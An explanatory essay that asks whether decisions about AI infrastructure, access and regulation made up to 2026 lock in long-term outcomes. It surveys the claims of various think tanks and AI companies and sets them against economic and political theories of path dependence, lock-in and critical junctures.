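# Were the years up to 2026 a critical window for how AI is deployed and governed?

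## What is claimed about the years up to 2026, and who claims it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, data centres and power lines that take years to build. Most people use it through a handful of companies, and governments have only begun to write laws for it. Some policymakers, researchers and companies claim that choices made on these matters up to about the end of 2026 will bind everyone for a long time. They usually speak of a closing window, meaning that the arrangements are easy to change for a few years and then become hard to change, so anyone who had no say early on has to live with the result.

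Some terms from economics and political science help state the claim exactly. Path dependence means that earlier events change which later outcomes are likely, even after the original causes are gone. Lock-in is strong path dependence, where after some moment the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much smaller and leaving the path is expensive, difficult or unlikely. A critical juncture is a short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than usual to decide a lasting outcome. A window is the time during which someone can still make a given choice without unacceptable expense or difficulty.

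Suppose a health ministry runs a tender for an AI system to read hospital scans. Doctors learn the winning supplier's system, programmers connect patient records to it, and when the contract ends the same supplier is the favourite to win again, though the officials who first picked it retired long ago. This lasting effect of an early choice is called path dependence. If the switching cost (what a user, firm or state must pay or give up to move to another supplier, standard or rule) grows until no minister would accept it, the ministry has reached lock-in, and the tender was the critical juncture. The ministry could no longer switch to a rival easily soon after the signing, but it may still be possible to make the supplier publish its error rates for as long as parliament can pass a law. Whether "the window" on AI is closing therefore depends on which choice is meant, and a good deal of the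 writing on 2026 doesn't specify this.

### What is supposed to be settling

The claim covers physical infrastructure, access and ownership, and rules.

Infrastructure here means data centres, their electricity supply, and compute, meaning the chips and computing power used to train and run AI systems. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, attribute the worry to long lead times. Planning a data centre takes months, but permits for power and land can take years, and the reported wait for a grid connection in the UK is about eight to ten years. They add that such long-term investments can leave a country with fewer options as technology and geopolitics change.

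Access and ownership concern who may use the strongest systems, on what terms, and who collects the profit. Governments increasingly depend on a small number of firms and jurisdictions, which is the background to Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026). Li and Mueller estimate that the United States and China together account for around 65% of global AI investment. Part of the fear is about increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so an early lead grows.

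Rules include statutes, technical standards, companies' voluntary commitments and international bodies. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of how African governments talk about AI, argues that the institutions and frameworks now being set up will shape the course of AI for decades.

One of the three can last while another changes. A country could depend on American data centres for twenty years while rewriting its AI law every year, or keep a bad AI law for a generation while the hardware is replaced five times.

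### Four conditions

The years up to 2026 were critical in the strong sense only if four things are true, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

1. Outcomes were open before. If a few rich firms were going to own most of the compute whatever anyone did in 2023 or 2024, there was nothing to decide, and the period was only the one in which the result became visible.
2. They narrowed by about 2026. A narrowing in 2015, or one that comes in 2034, does not help the claim.
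3. The narrowing lasts. "A long time" is elastic: a twenty-year power contract is long to a finance ministry, while the philosopher William MacAskill has in mind effects that last about as long as civilisation does.
4. People could tell at the time which choice was better. Otherwise "act now" is advice to do something, with no word about what.

The last condition gets the least attention and may be the hardest to meet. The reason is the Collingridge dilemma, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It holds that the effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. If that is right, the second and fourth conditions conflict, because nobody knows enough to choose well while outcomes are open, and the outcomes have narrowed by the time people do. The claim about 2026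 requires a period when the choice was still easy to make and people already knew enough to make it well.

### Claims that name a date

Three publications from around the start of 2026 single out that year. The one with the boldest title is *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by Chris McGuire, Kat Duffy and four other fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. Its joint introduction says that the coming year's decisions "help determine" where responsibility, power and opportunity end up, but only McGuire and Duffy argue for anything like a deciding year. McGuire thinks the world may be entering an "AI takeoff", with capabilities improving so fast that they transform economies and national security. Duffy points to the laws due to take effect. Michael Horowitz thinks AI superintelligence is unlikely and compares AI to electricity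 and the combustion engine. Adam Segal urges some humility about what outsiders know of China's progress. Jessica Brandt rejects the premise, arguing that a race has a single deciding moment and one winner, whereas competition between the United States and China is ongoing and has many parts, more like a decathlon.

The other two claims are milder. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, calls 2026 "a critical year for policy" in its *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* and says the year's decisions will set trajectories for years to come. Li and Mueller, who write for the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, call 2026 "the inflection point" for whether poorer economies share in AI infrastructure or fall further behind.

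Two more dates are deadlines for particular acts. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urged governments to reach an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Horowitz, a few months later, thought large binding agreements unlikely that year. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote on 9 September 2026 that the window was open "for now". He wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourns (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This deadline is real, because bills that have not passed when the sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, although the next Congress can take up the same bill within days.

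In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Sucha (2025) sets the longest of the dated windows and warns of the gravest consequences. He gives democratic societies three to five years, from 2025 to 2030, to establish effective governance before artificial general intelligence (AGI) may appear. AGI means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, though definitions differ. Sucha warns that failure could lead to permanent democratic disempowerment and irreversible safety risks. Counting from the brief's publication in July 2025, his window closes between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

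None of these speakers literally says that the choices expire on 31 December 2026. The two deadlines around that date are requests. The speakers who single out 2026 say its decisions will matter more than usual, which could be true even if 2027's matter just as much. Sucha does speak of permanence, but his dates run past 2026. The strong claim, that things settle by about 2026 and stay settled, largely combines his claim of permanence with the year that other speakers named.

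### Claims that say only "now"

A larger group gives no date. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote in *The closing window for AI governance* that the opportunity is "rapidly narrowing". It published the piece in mid-2025 to accompany ten scenarios of the AI future. Its researchers also worry that the European Union's AI Act, which took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, may turn out premature and tie institutions to a regulatory course that the technology does not follow. This second worry is in tension with the first, because acting within the window can lock in the wrong approach.

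The best-known appeal of 2026 is similarly open-ended. On 13 July more than 200 economists and AI researchers released a short statement, which its organisers presented in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They expect that AI could become radically more powerful within a decade and set off an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, in far less time. The key sentence for policy, reproduced in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing humans. The statement doesn't specify which institutions it means or when the work must be finished. The talk of a narrow window to prepare comes from press coverage such as The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*. Two of the organisers added remarks that fit together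 poorly. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt and that waiting for certainty means arriving too late. Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, said "We are driving in the fog", which suggests that people can't tell which choices are better. The statement does also ask for research, which could reduce that uncertainty.

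Iluobe and Selvan suggest that the window may be open to some people and closed to others, a possibility that the American and European writers mostly miss. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from African governments and the African Union, as well as national AI strategies. Every government stressed development, but hardly any addressed concentrated power or technological dependency. Meanwhile, a small number of states are building the international arrangements, and only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan fear what they call governance dependency, in which rules written elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities. They also note that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. On this view, the first condition needs qualifying, since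 outcomes can still be open in the United States but already settled in Zambia.

Two other pieces make the same claim about the present in terms of democracy. Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* that if the public does not shape the AGI agenda now, it may lose the chance altogether. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an article of 12 October, that the window for building in representation, transparency and accountability is "closing quickly". Austin's evidence is more concrete than usual. Six technology chiefs had just signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a standards body that the laboratories would fund themselves, with no public regulator over it.

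Claims without a date are hard to test. Most of these sentences could have been written just as well in 2023 or 2029.

| Who | Published | Date or period named | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucha | July 2025 | 2025–2030 | AGI may arrive |
| CFG | mid-2025 | none | AI moves faster than law |
| McGuire and colleagues | around January 2026 | 2026 | possible takeoff, investment, laws falling due |
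| Partnership on AI | around January 2026 | 2026 | crowded policy calendar |
| Li and Mueller | February 2026 | 2026 | infrastructure commitments |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | 13 July 2026 | none ("now") | fast economic change |
| Iluobe and Selvan | July 2026 | none | a few states are writing the rules |
| Lehane | 9 September 2026 | before Congress adjourns | capabilities outpacing institutions, bills taking shape |
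| Austin | 12 October 2026 | none | private deals are replacing public rules |
| Lazar and Pascal | undated | none ("now") | AGI may arrive |

### Why 2026?

Most of the reasons in that last column fall into four groups, and only some of them point at 2026.

The most common claim is that AGI may be near. Lazar and Pascal report that the people building the most advanced systems expect it in two to five years. Amodei thinks that one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". McGuire made a testable prediction that 2026 would bring systems that could carry out, on their own, projects that take a person a week. By September, Lehane was reporting that AI agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. That is close to what McGuire predicted, but the evidence is OpenAI's own research. Other forecasts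 put AGI later. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and call its arrival plausible between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. Two of them also wrote CFG's piece on the closing window.

Probably the best argument for 2026 counts back from a forecast of when AGI will arrive. If AGI arrives in 2030 and a major law takes more than three years to pass, as the AI Act did, legislators have to start by about 2026. This is a deadline for starting work, and it assumes that legislation moves at its ordinary speed. A parliament that works faster could start somewhat later. The deadline also moves by as many years as the forecast does, so if AGI arrives in 2040, legislators can start in 2036.

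Another reason given is the scale of investment. McGuire cites projections that American cloud providers will spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, double what they spent in 2024. Li and Mueller expect investment in AI-dedicated infrastructure to grow by 10–15% a year and pass $400 billion annually by 2030. Their figure is smaller despite being for a later year, so the two projections must measure different things. Either way, the sums are large and the buildings last. It is less clear what this shows about 2026 in particular. A country that applies for a grid connection in 2027 instead of 2026 gets it, other things equal, about a year later. That delay is a disadvantage, perhaps a serious one in a fast-moving field, but the same could be said of a delay in any year in which people are building.

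Duffy's list for 2026 included several laws due to take effect: new Illinois disclosure duties for employers and China's amended Cybersecurity Law in January, Colorado's AI Act in June, and, in August, California's labelling rules and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. The Partnership on AI adds several summits and dialogues. But it seems unlikely that rules become fixed on the date a law takes effect, because complaints, court cases and amendments begin with enforcement. The EU made changes even earlier, postponing the high-risk requirements in July, days before they were due to take effect.

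The remaining reason is political mood. Amodei saw many policymakers becoming more open to action after his company's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity. Lehane said several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards are in place. Such a mood can pass and then return after the next incident, so it is little evidence for the third condition unless it produces a law that lasts.

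### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly all of these people would benefit in some way if others believed them, most obviously the AI companies. Lehane wants national duties to fall on the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable general-purpose models, and he wants to spare start-ups. He does not want safety law to become a law about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or change them. A company that helps draft a rule will usually find it easier to comply with, and one national standard is cheaper to follow than many state ones. Still, some of what Lehane asks for would cost OpenAI money. He endorses four California bills, including some that the company had previously declined to endorse, and he accepts that development should slow or stop when safeguards fall behind.

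Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay and promised substantial financial backing for it. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, points out that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI put forward governance plans within five weeks in June and July, and calls the results "institutions pre-designed by the regulated". Görgen also criticizes the economists' appeal because it assigns no obligation to anyone in particular and refers to "our economy" as if gains and losses would be spread evenly across the world.

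That appeal also has ties to AI companies. Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*, and the signatories include OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Executives who warn that their product will outdo the Industrial Revolution are also advertising it. But Daron Acemoglu, an economist and Nobel laureate at MIT, signed too, and said that AI needs redirecting to benefit workers and society.

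The other stakes are smaller and more ordinary. Mueller heads Bain's AI business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and his article with Li promotes a Forum project on "digital embassies", which let a state keep its data abroad under agreed legal protection. Sucha asks for €5 billion a year of public investment. He also founded a knowledge platform on human agency in the age of AI, according to the author note to *AI’s Real Danger Is What It Does Well*. *Preserving human agency in the age of AI* (Sucha, 2025) applies the same three- to five-year window to human agency. CFG runs scenario exercises and recommends that governments do more of them. The committee behind the Partnership on AI's priorities includes people from Apple, Microsoft, Google, IBM and civil-society groups. Iluobe and Selvan want African governments to have a say and have no apparent commercial stake.

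The speakers' interests are a reason to give little weight to the word "now" by itself and to look at the support each speaker offers for it. They are not strong evidence that the claims are false, because the same people would have the same interests if the window really were closing.

### Earlier windows

Two earlier appeals set a length of time that has since run out.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused. Instead, governments and companies met at Bletchley Park in England that November, and companies made voluntary safety commitments. The idea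 of a pause seemed dead for a while, but in September 2026 Lehane, on behalf of OpenAI, was asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. It was by then too late to pause before anything stronger than GPT-4 existed, but a later pause was evidently still possible.

The second appeal, which Anthropic made on 31 October 2024, set a firmer deadline. It called on governments to act within eighteen months, by the end of April 2026, saying that the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* based this urgency on AI systems' test results. In a year the best systems had gone from solving about 2% of a set of real software problems to 49%, and the top score on the hardest part of a science test had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic wanted developers to publish their safety policies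 and test results, and to have incentives to make those policies good. It also wanted the rules to be simple and narrow. It preferred federal law, with state laws as a fallback.

By the deadline, the backstop of state laws was partly in place. Amodei lists transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, the last of them from early 2026. Congress had not passed the national requirements that were the first choice, and Lehane was still asking for them in September. Meanwhile, the danger Anthropic had forecast appeared roughly on time. About a year before the 2024 post, it had warned of real risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, or roughly between late 2025 and late 2026. In June 2026 Amodei regarded the cyber risk as plainly present and thought biological risks might soon follow. In that sense one window did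 close, because it is too late to act before the first serious cyber risks appear.

Amodei did not conclude that it was too late, however. Two months after the eighteen months ended, he asked for considerably more than the 2024 post had. He wanted mandatory third-party testing of the largest models and a government power to block their release, as in aviation safety. He judged governments' early steps to be at least a year behind the technology. He also defended having waited, arguing that legislation written in 2023 or 2024 stood a high risk of imposing pointless duties while missing the most important dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. This view is convenient for the head of a company that would have had to comply. If he is right, though, the people who were told in 2023 that time was running out did not yet know enough to use that time well, beyond asking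 for disclosure.

Two cases are little evidence, and both concern rules. We can learn little from them about data centres or who owns the companies, where a missed deadline may be harder to make up for.

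## How do technologies and institutions become hard to change?

A missed deadline does lasting damage only if the choice gets harder to undo while people wait. In the 1980s economists explained how a technology can become hard to replace even when every buyer behaves sensibly. Political scientists later used the same idea to explain why laws and agencies last. Scholars in both fields still argue about how often this happens and how much harm it does.

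### A model with two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur described an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and nobody minds which side of the road to drive on. People start out on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers soon join it. Someone who knew every driver's preferences could not have predicted the side, because a dog running into the road might have decided it. Saying afterwards that the side won because it was better would also be a mistake.

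Arthur (1983) turned this story into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Getting it into a journal took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he first issued it. The 1989 version has been cited over 13,000 times, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, each because an old machine has worn out, so nobody can wait. Each buyer chooses the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The payoff has a fixed part and a part that depends on how many people have already adopted the technology, $n_A$ for A and $n_B$ for B.

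| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r n_A$ | $b_R + r n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s n_A$ | $b_S + s n_B$ |

Because of the natural preferences, $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. Each earlier adopter adds $r$ or $s$ to the payoff, so returns are increasing when these numbers are positive. Arthur expects this mainly because of learning. People who use a machine discover its faults, and later buyers get a better version.

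An R-type gives up A for B once $b_R + r n_B$ is greater than $a_R + r n_A$. Rearranged, this gives a condition on A's lead:

$$n_A - n_B < -\frac{a_R - b_R}{r}$$

An S-type gives up B for A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

Between these two thresholds everybody buys their favourite, so A's lead goes up by one whenever an R-type arrives and down by one whenever an S-type does. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers arrive. To this observer the lead moves like the winnings in a coin-tossing game. Once it crosses either threshold, both types buy the same technology, and every purchase puts that technology further ahead.

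Suppose each type values its favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value, and buyers choose their favourite in a tie. If B is two ahead, an R-type values both equally and stays with A. If B is three ahead, the R-type switches. So a lead of three in either direction locks the market. This happens after nine adopters on average, because a fair coin-tossing game that starts at zero takes an average of 3 × 3 = 9 tosses to reach plus or minus three. The number varies widely. One time in four, the first three buyers are all of the same type and the market locks immediately, while about one time in eighteen it is still undecided after 21 buyers.

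In this example A and B are equally likely to win. If the S-types had a weaker preference, valuing A at 9 instead of 8, a lead of two would be enough for A, while B would still need three. A would then win 60% of the time. So even with full knowledge of supply and demand, the observer can work out the odds but can't say who will win.

The effect of early accidents on market share fades under constant or diminishing returns. Under constant returns, where $r$ and $s$ are zero, a lead changes nobody's payoff, so R-types always buy A and S-types always buy B. After 10,000 buyers, luck typically gives one technology a lead of about 100 machines, which moves A's market share only half a percentage point from 50%. If instead each earlier adopter lowers a technology's payoff by 1, a technology that gets three ahead loses its own supporters until the other catches up. Arthur's example of diminishing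 returns is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites.

### What it costs to get out

In the increasing-returns case, suppose A locks the market at the ninth buyer, with six adopters to B's three. The next S-type would get 14 from A and 13 from B, so a government could keep B in the market with a subsidy of 1. If it does nothing until a hundred people have bought, A has 97 adopters and B still has three. The next S-type now gets 105 from A and 13 from B, so the subsidy has to be 92. To sell a single machine, a new technology with no users would have to be worth more than 105 to an S-type or more than 107 to an R-type, which is over ten times what either type thought its favourite was worth at the start.

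Change never becomes impossible in this example, but the price of reversing the result rises by 1 with each purchase. The window for choosing B closes when that price exceeds what the government is prepared to pay. Arthur also warns that subsidies become an imprecise tool under increasing returns. A subsidy that is too small does nothing, and one that is large enough can shift the whole market to the other technology, so a government that wants road and rail to share freight, for instance, has trouble keeping both viable.

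These enormous numbers depend on each adopter adding as much value as the last, without limit. If the makers have nothing more to learn after ten adopters, A is never worth more than 18 to S-types, and they will choose a newcomer worth 19 to them however many people own A. Arthur accepts that rival technologies can share a market when returns level off like this. So for any real technology, it matters a great deal whether the leader's advantage is still growing.

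How hard it is to abandon a technology or institution also depends on who is trying to leave. The buyers in the model act alone, and a driver who switches sides of the road alone is likely to crash. A government can move everyone at once, as Sweden did on one day in September 1967, when it switched to driving on the right after more than two centuries on the left.

### QWERTY and the argument about harm

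The most famous real case is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its type bars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession, and because the bars hit the paper from below, she might not notice until she lifted the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms manufacturer that took over production in 1873, more or less finished the layout.

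QWERTY had only a small early lead, with hardly more than 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers had already found ways to print without type bars, which removed the original reason for the layout. Some sold machines whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

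David's explanation is touch typing, which spread from the late 1880s and which people learned on Remington's layout from the start. A typewriter was of little use to an office without someone trained on its keyboard. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, and as more typists learned it, offices had more reason to buy the machines. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, and by the 1890s more cheaply than before, but typists could not easily retrain their fingers, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

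David also claims the result was bad. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1932 made up the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that figure is right, offices have been passing up an easy gain for decades.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, think that people run several different claims together when they tell such stories. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

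1. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. They give the example of a person who parts his hair on the left once, on a whim, and does so for life.
2. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People regret it, and changing course is expensive.
3. In the third degree, people knew or could have known of a better option that was really attainable, and still failed to take it.

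The worked example above shows first-degree path dependence. A and B are mirror images, so neither is a mistake, and even the S-types gain from having everyone on one technology. An S-type who buys after 97 people have chosen A gets 105, but would have got only 60 from B if the first hundred buyers had split evenly. Liebowitz and Margolis think that first- and second-degree cases are very common and that economists have always known about them. They object that writers establish the first degree, which nobody disputes, and then leave readers believing in the third.

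The fourth condition of the strong claim about 2026 requires third-degree lock-in. Second-degree lock-in would be just as hard to escape, but advance warning would not have helped, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the third degree is rare because somebody could usually make money by preventing it. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B only 4, but B improves faster and is the better choice for a large market. If all the buyers know this, they choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, the mistake is of the second degree. The third degree arises only if some people know that B is better but fail to profit from it. An owner of B could subsidise the first few users and recover the money from later ones, just as a landowner offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district.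 Since B creates more value in the end, its owner can afford to spend more than A's. Arthur's model leaves out this possibility because nobody in it owns a technology or sets its price.

They support the argument with a case that people often cite against them. Sony brought out its Betamax video recorder in 1975, with tapes that lasted an hour. The rival VHS format reached American shops about two years later, with four-hour tapes, and within months it was outselling Beta. By mid-1979 it led by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer but Sony had adopted it. *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture in two reviews and the Beta picture in one, and found no difference in a fourth. These reviews don't support the popular story that Beta had the better picture and lost through bad luck. Buyers abandoned Beta, despite its head start, because they wanted tapes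 long enough for a film or a football game.

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1990 that the actual history of the QWERTY keyboard does not show a harmful mistake. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient responses to users' needs and the technical problems of the time. That finding concerns the layouts' origins and doesn't settle whether QWERTY suits a modern keyboard. Still, if the best-known example of harmful lock-in is this doubtful, there probably aren't many clear ones. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior products had no empirical support in private markets.

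Their standard makes this conclusion easier to reach because it counts the expense of getting everyone to agree as part of the cost of switching. If millions of people would be better off with another format but nobody can organise the move at a reasonable cost, they do not consider staying put a mistake. This is a fair test of whether a market has failed, but it is less helpful to a minister who wants to know whether preventing the situation next time would be worthwhile, or whether the state could organise the move more cheaply than a company. Their remedy also requires someone who can invest in the better option and collect the gains.

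*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a kind of lock-in for AI specifically. It extends Arthur's idea from the products people buy to the habits they form with AI systems, which no company can own. Checking an AI system's answer takes time, and a user who has had mostly good answers may sensibly stop. When many people do this independently, the standards of evidence that they all rely on get worse. Hila models the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking, though all would be better off if everyone checked. In an office where nobody else checks, one conscientious employee does all the work of checking while most of the benefit goes to others. Hila thinks that professional norms and institutional rules can get people out of this trap, and treats such patterns as stable only until conditions change, for example when users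 catch the system in enough errors. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how many people have stopped checking. But the mechanism does not depend on any one supplier, so a firm could change AI providers every year and its staff could still have the same habit.

### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Margolis and Liebowitz limited their conclusion to private markets and acknowledged that economists knew less about the rest of life. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, had already tried to explain why history matters so much in organisations. He points out that people can coordinate without anyone in charge if past experience has taught them what to expect of each other, and that an organisation's communication channels and codes resemble long-lived equipment. For example, hundreds of people in a government department may all know what a certain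 form means and whom to call about it, and a better form would be useless until they had all learned it.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that self-reinforcement is more common and more powerful in politics than in markets, partly because political action is collective. A shopper who prefers another brand can buy it, but a voter who prefers another electoral system can't get it by acting alone. Laws also bind people who dislike them, so opponents can't opt out as dissatisfied customers can. And people who gain power under a set of rules can use it to change those rules in their own favour and gain more power, whereas a company with a large market share has no comparable authority over its rivals.

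Pierson also thought that the forces that correct mistakes are weaker in politics. A firm with a bad product loses money and may go bankrupt, so its owners learn that something is wrong. A bad law produces no profit or loss to measure, its effects mix with those of many other laws, and its defenders can blame something else. Politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to make sacrifices now for improvements that will take ten. *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change* (Hogan, 2019) summarises Pierson's view that policies therefore tend to become harder to reverse the longer they run.

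Some of this difficulty is deliberate. People who write a constitution or a treaty often require large majorities to amend it because they do not trust their successors. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that governments may make redistributive arrangements hard to alter so that the parties to a political bargain will keep to it. On this view, the difficulty of changing the arrangement is part of the bargain, and the parties might not have agreed without it.

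Pierson's argument is persuasive about why a bad law can last for decades, but the binding force of law can also make change easier. A parliament can change with one vote something that consumers could never have changed by shopping around, and the Swedish drivers did not have to persuade each other to switch. How hard a rule is to change depends a lot on how many people have to agree, and an international treaty requires the agreement of far more people than a minister's guidance note.

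### Critical junctures

If institutions reinforce themselves, we also need to explain when they start. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a short period with a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect a particular outcome. Most scholars now work from this definition or argue with it. Two measures follow from it. One is how much more likely choices are to matter during the juncture than before and after it, and the other is how long the legacy lasts relative to the juncture itself.

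During the health ministry's tender for a system to read hospital scans, an official's opinion of the rival suppliers may decide what doctors use. In an ordinary year it has almost no effect, so the jump in the official's influence is large. If the tender takes six months and the winner stays for fifteen years, the legacy is thirty times as long as the juncture. If the tender takes five years and the ministry changes supplier after another five, the two are equally long and it would be odd to call the tender critical. Capoccia and Kelemen also think a long juncture leaves less room for choice, because the usual constraints have time to return.

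By this standard, some of the classic examples look weak. Hogan points out that one well-known study treats a 23-year period in Peru as a single juncture, and that other scholars have described junctures that lasted decades, often longer than their legacies. Hogan requires the change to be significant, swift and enduring. He also notes that most crises lead to no juncture, only to more of the same policy or to small adjustments. The size of a crisis alone therefore doesn't show that its outcome will last.

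The second measure compares a juncture with its legacy, which historians can do because the legacy has already happened. In December 2026, an observer can examine whether this year's choices about AI had unusual influence, but can only forecast how long their legacy will last.

Capoccia adds in *Critical Junctures*, a later handbook chapter, that a critical juncture can end without any change. If people seriously considered a reform and narrowly rejected it, the period was still critical, because the outcome could easily have been different. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss. To show that one occurred, a historian has to find out who the main decision-makers were, which options they really had, how close they came to choosing another one, and what would probably have followed. The 2023 call for a pause in AI training would count as a near miss only if some laboratory came close to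 pausing.

Scholars also have to say which institution a juncture is critical for. A tax office may carry on unchanged during a revolution, and a single agency may go through its most important year in quiet times. So, as with windows, a claim about 2026 can be checked only once it names what was being settled, such as who owns the largest data centres.

Capoccia and Kelemen also disagree with Arthur about which events matter. In his model, the winner emerges from many small decisions, none of them important in itself. They think political institutions usually don't begin this way, because some people's decisions count for far more than others'. On this view, a historian should study the decisions of cabinet members, or perhaps of company leaders in the case of AI, before those of the wider public.

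Other scholars doubt that the choices made during a juncture explain much. The political scientist James Robinson and Daron Acemoglu, who signed the economists' statement of July 2026, describe a critical juncture as a large event that upsets the balance of power in a country and magnifies small existing differences. Two countries may face the same shock and develop differently because one started with slightly stronger institutions. If this is usually what happens, outcomes were less open beforehand than they looked, and the first of the four conditions for a critical period is harder to meet.

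The British Reform Act of 1832, which changed who could vote and how parliament represented the country, suggests that both sides have a point. Capoccia relies here on Thomas Ertman, who found that the public had demanded parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century. This demand rose in hard times and fell in wars, and for about eighty years it did not lead to reform. Reform happened when it did because of decisions by a handful of politicians between 1827 and 1835, including the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel, who would have had nothing to decide without the long-standing demand.

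### Change without a juncture

In the picture so far, short bursts of choice separate long periods of stability. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen objected to this picture in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and Thelen developed the objection with James Mahoney in 2010. They think that institutions often change profoundly without any dramatic moment, and that scholars who look only for dramatic moments will miss these changes. Collier and Munck write in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research* (2022) that one of the main criticisms of research on critical junctures is now that it neglects gradual change.

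Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways institutions change gradually. In layering, reformers leave an old rule in place and add a new one beside it. A government afraid to cut state pensions may introduce tax breaks for private ones, and after thirty years most of the money may be in the private system. In drift, the rule stays the same while the world changes around it. A minimum wage that parliament never raises loses value through inflation, although nobody voted to cut it. In conversion, people put an existing institution to a new use. In 1897, Germany gave associations of craftsmen control over apprenticeships, partly to strengthen a conservative group against the labour movement. Trade unions later helped run the training system that grew out of this arrangement. In displacement, people remove the old rules and bring in new ones, sometimes a piece at a time as an alternative gains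 supporters.

The likely type of change depends on how easily opponents can block formal change and how much room the rule's wording leaves for interpretation. When opponents can block repeal, reformers tend to add a layer if the wording is tight, while drift is more likely if officials have discretion over how to apply the rule. When opponents are weak, reformers can replace a tightly worded rule but may only need to convert a loosely worded one.

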